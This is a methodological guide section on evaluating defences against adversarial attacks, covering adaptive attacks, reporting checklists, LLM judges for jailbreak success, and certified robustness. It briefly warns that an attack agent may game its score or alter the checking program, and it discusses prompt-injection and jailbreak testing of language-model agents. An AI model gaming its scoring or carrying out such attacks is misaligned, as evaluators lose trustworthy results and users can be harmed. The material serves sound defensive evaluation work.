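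Agents are most useful when the standard attack doesn't fit the defence or its search stalls. The evidence that they help is strongest for trying many variants and settings of a known attack. It is less certain that they can read a defence's code and rewrite it to provide gradients, but an evaluator can easily check the rewrite by running both versions on the same images and comparing their outputs. In the 2025 tests, running an agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so even a modest chance of success can justify trying one.

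A person still has to set the threat model and write down the decision rule, because an agent will optimize whatever its score measures. The agent shouldn't be able to change the program that checks the budget and counts successes. The final test should use examples the agent has never seen. Whether the score is very good or poor, a person should read some of the successful attacks and the code that produced them.

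Someone also has to judge whether an automated attack was strong enough for its failure to be evidence of robustness. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for language-model agents, reports an attack success rate of 0% on two benchmarks under adaptive attacks. On a third, AgentDojo, its designers tried an automated attack tool called AutoDojo, but left it out of their adaptive tests because it hardly improved on the original attacks. They acknowledge that this setting needs stronger attacks. Until someone runs them, AutoDojo's failure is weak evidence that the defence is robust there. Running AutoDojo on the same model without the defence would show whether the tool works in that setting at all.

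## Report the result and judge a published one

Readers of a published defence usually have only the final accuracy, a table of attacks and a short description of how the designers ran them. Several guidelines list what designers should report. These lists overlap on most points, but they barely cover whether the attack's objective suits how the model was trained.

### What the guidelines ask for

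The 2019 checklist from Carlini and colleagues has three parts: severe flaws that can invalidate a result, common pitfalls, and checks for special cases. The severe flaws include a vague threat model, an attack that lacks access to the complete defence, and failure to report accuracy without an attack. In the checklist's only line on the training loss, Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to change the attack's loss "as appropriate to cause misclassification". They also warn that any change to a model's architecture or training is likely to affect how well standard attacks work. If a defence contains layers without a derivative, its designers should explain why they needed them.

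After breaking the Max-Mahalanobis network, Tramèr and colleagues advised evaluators to study the attack loss carefully whenever a defence changes the training loss. They also warned that BPDA only works for functions that are already almost differentiable. In their view, the main evaluation should consist solely of adaptive attacks, with all others in an appendix.

For language models, Nasr and colleagues draw four lessons, none of which concerns the training loss. Small fixed sets of attacks are misleading, surviving an automated attack doesn't show that a defence is robust, people still find attacks that programs miss, and automatic scoring can be wrong. They want human testers to know every detail of the defence, and they advise designers to spend some time trying to break their own defences by hand.

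The US standards institute, NIST (2025), recommends in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that researchers try to break the defences they propose and assess robustness and accuracy together. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) concluded from experiments on AI agents that tests for prompt injection need to be adaptive.

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a five-step process for evaluating safeguards against misuse, which stop users from getting harmful help from a model. Developers state what the safeguards must achieve, list them, gather evidence that they work, plan regular re-tests, and decide whether all this is sufficient. The institute also wants outsiders to gather or review the evidence. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example of a safety case, an evidence-based argument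 that a system is safe enough to use.

Detailed official guidance on how to attack a defence is still scarce. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document on evaluations, but it does not cover red-team or safeguard testing. In January that year, CAISI asked in the Federal Register (2026) for case studies and recommendations on securing AI agents, partly to help it write technical guidelines. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method that organisations can use to design their own tests of any AI system.

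Carlini's checklist and Tramèr's themes both call for adapting an attack to the defence, but neither requires designers to write down the training loss, the decision rule and the attack objective together and explain why they fit. Without that explanation, a designer can follow the advice to change the loss and still choose a bad one. On five of the six networks with dummy classes, for example, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss weakened the attack.

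Searches that work directly on text also maximise a score, so the evaluator still has to show that a higher score brings the attack closer to success.

### A list for the evaluator

An evaluator can fill in the following list during the work and publish it with the result.

1. State what the attacker wants, knows and may change. If the defence depends on a secret, explain why attackers can't discover it through queries and how the defender would replace it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a fixed random vector added to a network's output, which an attacker can find by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. For a language model, state whether the attacker has the weights, the output probabilities or only the generated text.
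2. Write down the training loss, the decision rule and the attack objective, and explain why the objective fits. For example: "Training reduces the distance to the correct class point. The system returns the class of the nearest point. Our attack maximises the distance to the correct point minus the distance to a chosen wrong one. If this is positive, the answer is wrong."
3. List every layer or step that rounds, jumps, draws random numbers or rejects inputs, and say how the attack handled it. Carlini and colleagues suggest putting the same non-differentiable layers into an undefended model, which the attack should still defeat. For a random defence, they suggest fixing the random numbers first. If the attack still fails, it probably has a fault that has nothing to do with randomness.
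4. Give the compute per input. An attack with 200 steps, 10 random starts, 9 wrong classes and 20 random draws per step needs 360,000 gradient calculations per image. Also report how much accuracy changed when the number of steps doubled.
5. Describe the attacks that failed and what they revealed. Tramèr and colleagues complain that earlier papers usually showed only the final, successful attack, so readers couldn't learn how anyone had found it. A short table of varied, well-tuned attacks is more useful than a long one of near-copies.
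6. Report the share of inputs that survived every attack, the number of inputs and the accuracy without an attack. With 500 images and a result of 62%, the sampling error alone is about four points either way. If the defence rejects suspicious inputs, show how many ordinary inputs it rejects at different thresholds.
7. Run the same attack on the model without the defence. If the defence includes adversarial training, also test a model that has only adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found that many combined defences were less robust than adversarial training alone.
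8. Release the code, the exact weights used in the test and the altered inputs, with one command that runs the complete defence. According to Carlini and colleagues, Athalye's team spent five times as long rebuilding defences as attacking them. The altered inputs let other people check that the attack stayed within its budget.

### Questions for the reader

A reviewer may not have time to run an attack, but can find many faults by reading the paper.

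| Question | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| What loss did training use, and what did the attack maximise? | A new training loss with a cross-entropy attack, or no stated objective |
| How does the finished system choose its answer? | Distances, votes, thresholds or extra classes that the objective ignores |
| How did the gradient get through unusual layers? | A layer that rounds or jumps, with no mention of a stand-in |
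| Did the attack include every part of the system? | Inputs made for the classifier alone, then passed through the defence |
| What did the designers change to make the attack adaptive? | An attack copied from a paper on another defence |
| How long did the search run? | Ten or twenty steps from one start, with no test of more |
| Do the results fit together? | Accuracy that hardly falls with a larger budget, or very different results from two standard losses |
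| Are the attacks really different? | Several versions of PGD presented as independent evidence |
| Did all the models face the same attacks? | A rival's result from a stronger attack, or a published figure that someone has since disproved |

One of Tramèr's thirteen cases shows how inconsistent results can reveal a fault. Turning a Weakness into a Strength, the paper on the detector with two conflicting checks, reported that in one setting PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with the margin loss. Changing the loss usually makes a difference of a few percentage points at most, so Tramèr and colleagues read the code and found that its version of PGD left out the sign function.

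Without the sign function, the length of each step depends on the size of the gradient. The cross-entropy gradient is tiny when the network is confident, so the attack hardly changes the image. The margin loss is less affected. The detector contained the same mistake, because it counted PGD steps to estimate how far an image was from the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues think the defence would probably have worked better with standard PGD.

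### An invented abstract

The following abstract is invented, but its claims resemble those of several defences described earlier.

> We train an image classifier to place each image near a learned point for its class, and add an input layer that removes noise by rounding pixel values. On CIFAR-10, our model classifies 93% of unaltered images correctly and reaches 62% robust accuracy against an adaptive PGD attack with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255. Accuracy falls by only three points when we double the budget. Transfer attacks are weaker than PGD, which shows that our model does not mask gradients.

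The designers replaced the usual training loss, but the abstract doesn't specify what the attack maximised. If the attack maximised cross-entropy, it may have failed for the same reasons as the attack on the Max-Mahalanobis network. The word "adaptive" doesn't make this clear, because it could refer to a new objective, a stand-in for the rounding layer or just a different step size.

PGD also needs a stand-in for the rounding layer, and the abstract mentions none. But accuracy fell by 31 points, and a random starting point alone is unlikely to explain that. The attack therefore probably had some usable gradient, but a reader can't tell how good it was.

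The small drop at twice the budget is more worrying, because defences with no sign of masking lost 26 to 34 points in Gomes's tests. The search is also short, and the transfer attack result is weak evidence.

The 62% figure is possible, since the leading CIFAR-10 model of early 2021 did better. But the abstract mentions no adversarial training, so the designers need to explain where such high robustness comes from.

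If a reviewer can request only one experiment, it should be PGD that maximises the distance to the correct point minus the distance to a wrong one, repeated for each wrong point. The attack should use the real rounding layer on the forward pass and treat it as the identity on the backward pass. If accuracy stays near 62% after several hundred steps and several starts, the claim becomes much more credible. Until then, a reader should treat 62% as an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the true value may be far lower.

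### No rule for when to stop

Designers may object that no amount of testing will satisfy a critic, because an evaluator can always try another attack. The guidelines do set a demanding standard. Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" attacker, who spends whatever time it takes to find the best attack. Nasr and colleagues write that a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

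But an evaluator can still give good reasons for stopping. Tramèr and colleagues had to do so for the system of adversarially trained detectors, which kept some accuracy under their best attacks. They gave four reasons for thinking that a better attack would not lower it much further:

- The defence was simple, and nothing in it suggested gradient masking.
- Its designers had shown that an unlimited attack on a detector produced recognisable pictures of the detector's class, as happens with other robust models.
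- The new attacks were simple too, which left less room for programming errors and for objectives that waste part of the budget.
- Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more point.

These reasons let a reader judge the decision to stop, which a bare accuracy figure doesn't. They don't prove anything, though, and Tramèr and colleagues invite readers to look for a better attack. A designer could adopt a similar stopping rule before testing begins, such as stopping only when the diagnostic checks show no fault, more compute has almost no effect, and two different objectives built from the decision rule give similar results. This makes it harder to stop as soon as the figure looks good.

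However thoroughly a defence is tested, it can still rely on attacks requiring too much computation. Encryption does this successfully, because breaking it would take more computation than anyone can perform. Nasr and colleagues object to defences that a group of graphics processors could break in a day.

### Who has to do the work

Designers can also object that the burden is one-sided, because they have to consider every attack the threat model allows, while a critic needs only one that works. NIST acknowledges that trying to break one's own defence is often difficult and slow, which makes evaluations less rigorous.

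It makes sense for a defence's designers to do most of the testing, because they make the claim and usually know best where the defence might be weak. If they don't test it properly, it may be a long time before anyone else does. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing a defence, only one set out to re-test earlier ones.

Carlini and colleagues insist that critics keep their attacks within the threat model the designers stated. If the designers claim robustness to changes of Euclidean length up to 1.5, an attack that instead limits the change per pixel may reveal something useful, but it doesn't refute the claim. Critics should also let others check their work, because attacks can contain errors, such as the budget error Fort found in the attack on *Ensemble everything everywhere*. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defences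 before publishing and offered them code or adversarial examples.

Designers hope that their defence works, so an outside test is valuable even when they are careful. UK AISI suggests using specialist testing organisations or bug bounties, which pay people for finding faults. A small research group that can't afford either can still publish a new idea with a preliminary test, as long as it doesn't claim to have shown that the defence is robust.

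### Goals that are hard to define

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that attacks on language models have much less clear goals than attacks on image classifiers. Everyone can agree on whether a classifier has mistaken a cat for a dog. A jailbreak succeeds if the model produces something harmful, but "harmful" has no formal definition. People without expert knowledge struggle to judge, for example, whether a model's instructions for building a bomb would work.

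Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and Rando and colleagues describe several ways this can go wrong. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, which makes the defence look too weak. An attack may also cause the judge to label a harmful answer as harmless, which makes the defence look too strong. If the defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, it can score almost perfectly because both models miss the same harmful answers.

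If a judge recognises only 80% of successful attacks and never counts a failed one as a success, a measured attack success rate of 40% means a true rate of 50%. An evaluator can detect this error only by reading a sample of the attacks that the judge counted as failures, because the apparent successes are all real.

Prompt injection is easier to score, because a program can often check whether an agent sent the email or deleted the file. Rando and colleagues agree, but point out that realistic test environments take a lot of work to build and that attackers can write almost anything. Developers also update commercial models without announcing it, so an evaluator should record the version and date of each test.

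For scientific work, Rando and colleagues recommend narrower problems with precise rules. One such problem might give an agent 100 fixed tasks and let the attacker add 200 tokens to one email. The attack would succeed if the agent sent a message to a particular address. Researchers could then compare defences fairly, although a good result would be little evidence of how a defence handles attackers who don't keep to those rules. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that a model that fails a test with limited pixel changes would almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, but that passing the test doesn't imply the model would withstand them.

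Vaguely defined attack goals are a bigger problem for claims of robustness than for attacks. One plainly harmful answer reveals a weakness even without a definition of harm, but a claim that attacks fail 98% of the time depends on exactly what counts as failure.

### What a certificate guarantees

Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a proof that none exists within a given budget. NIST lists three classes of defence that have held up against attacks: randomised smoothing and formal verification, which provide such a proof, and adversarial training, which does not.

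Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one with a guarantee. The system adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise on each pixel value has a standard deviation of σ, and the most common answer has a probability of at least p, then no change shorter than R can alter the smoothed system's answer:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p), for p above ½

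R is a Euclidean length, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. For pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9 give R = 0.64. The proof depends only on how often the classifier gives each answer, so it still holds if the classifier was trained with an unusual loss or has a layer without a derivative.

The threat model matters as much for a certificate as for an attack. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.74, far beyond the certified radius of 0.64. If every value changes by the same amount, this certificate covers changes of up to about 2.9/255, so it doesn't support a claim of robustness at the usual budget of 8/255.

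The guarantee also takes a lot of computation, because the system can only estimate p by running the classifier repeatedly. If the designers accept a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong, 100 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most 0.75 at σ = 0.5, and 100,000 copies can certify at most 1.9, even when the classifier gives every copy the same answer. Many inputs get no useful certificate, and although more noise increases the possible radius, it usually lowers accuracy because it makes images harder to recognise.

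Formal verification analyses the network's calculations directly. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, and the permitted inputs keep a between 1 and 2 and b between 0 and 1. Its output then lies between 1 and 4. A simple verifier calculates such ranges for every layer. If the lowest possible logit for the correct class is above the highest possible logit for every other class, none of the permitted inputs is an adversarial example. The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so this method can fail to certify a robust network. More exact methods take much more computation. NIST notes that verification doesn't scale well and supports only some kinds of operation, so it may not work on an unusual architecture.

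Both methods give proofs about particular inputs. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a proof for every image in a test set doesn't cover the next image the system receives. The results can still be used to estimate how many similar images would pass, as with ordinary accuracy. Smoothing can also certify each new image as it arrives, but it certifies only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

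Certificates therefore answer the stopping-rule objection well when the budget is small and precisely defined. They help much less against phishing pages, which can change in many visible ways, or against prompt injection. Rando and colleagues see little hope of well-founded guarantees for language models while the attacker's goals and permitted inputs remain so hard to define.

### Wording the claim

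A careful claim names the threat model, the attacks and the inputs, and treats the result as an upper bound. If the designers in the invented abstract ran the missing attack and accuracy stayed at 62%, they could write:

> We tested the model on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images against an attacker who knows the whole system and may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The model misclassified 70 images before any attack, and at least one of our attacks succeeded on each of 310 more. Robust accuracy on these images is therefore at most 62%. Our strongest attack compared the distances to the correct and wrong class points, and treated the rounding layer as the identity on the backward pass. Doubling its number of steps lowered accuracy by less than one point, but a different attack might lower it further.

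Shorter claims need the same care:

| Claim that goes too far | Wording that the test supports |
|---|---|
| The model is robust to adaptive attacks. | The three attacks we designed for this defence left 62% accuracy. |
| The model does not mask gradients. | The checks listed here found no sign of gradient masking. |
| The defence reduces attack success to 0%. | None of 300 attempts with this attack succeeded. |
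| The model is certified robust. | For 45% of test images, the answer is correct and no change shorter than 0.5 in Euclidean length can alter it. |

If the 300 attempts are independent and use typical tasks, the attack's true success rate on such tasks is probably below 1%. That limit applies only to the attack the evaluator ran, and a better attack could still succeed every time.
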